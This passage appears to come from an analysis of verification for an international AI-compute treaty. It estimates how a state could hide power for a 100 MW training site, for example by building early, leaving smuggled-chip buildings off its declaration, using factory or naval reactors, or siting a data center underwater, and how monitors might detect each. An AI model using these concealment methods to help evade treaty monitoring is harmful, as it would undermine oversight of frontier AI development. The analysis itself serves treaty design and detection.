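The easiest way to hide a power supply may be to build it before an agreement takes effect. Until then, a state can build data centers legally, and a new 100 MW site attracts little attention among the many others. Building early also avoids months of suspicious construction later. China might not have to build anything, because the chips already smuggled into the country presumably have power. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, which would draw about 920 MW at 1.4 kW each. The state would only have to leave some of the buildings that house them off its declaration.

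Monitors could look for these buildings in old satellite images. A site that looked like a data center in 2026 and is missing from the declaration would be a good target for inspection. The method would work less well for ordinary-looking buildings and old factories. Someone would also have to collect and examine the images before the agreement. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, so the record would have many gaps.

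A state can also avoid much of the usual delay in getting 100 MW by using the captive power plant of a suitable factory. Metal traders would notice if it diverted 1,000 MW, though, so a secret training run would still take as long as it does at a 100 MW site.

A nuclear reactor would avoid the turbines' fuel deliveries and exhaust gases. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts and conclude that substantial covert generation may be possible. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a 100 MW site would have to get rid of roughly 300 MW of heat in total. Few states can build such reactors, and a new one would take years, so this option would mainly suit a state that already had one.

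Other hiding places are much more expensive. Teague and colleagues judge that an underwater data center could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but would require significant money and time. They conclude that it would make sense only for an operator who cared more about concealment than about cost or performance.

Finally, a state that controls all the records of its electricity use would avoid warnings from a utility or permit office, but the cooling equipment and the people who work at the site could still reveal it. At a 100 MW site prepared in advance, a run would pass 10^25 operations in about four days. That is less than the five days the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state to explain itself, so secrecy would delay such a state very little. A run of 10^27 operations at the same site would still take 14 months, during which the state would have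 to keep every technician quiet.
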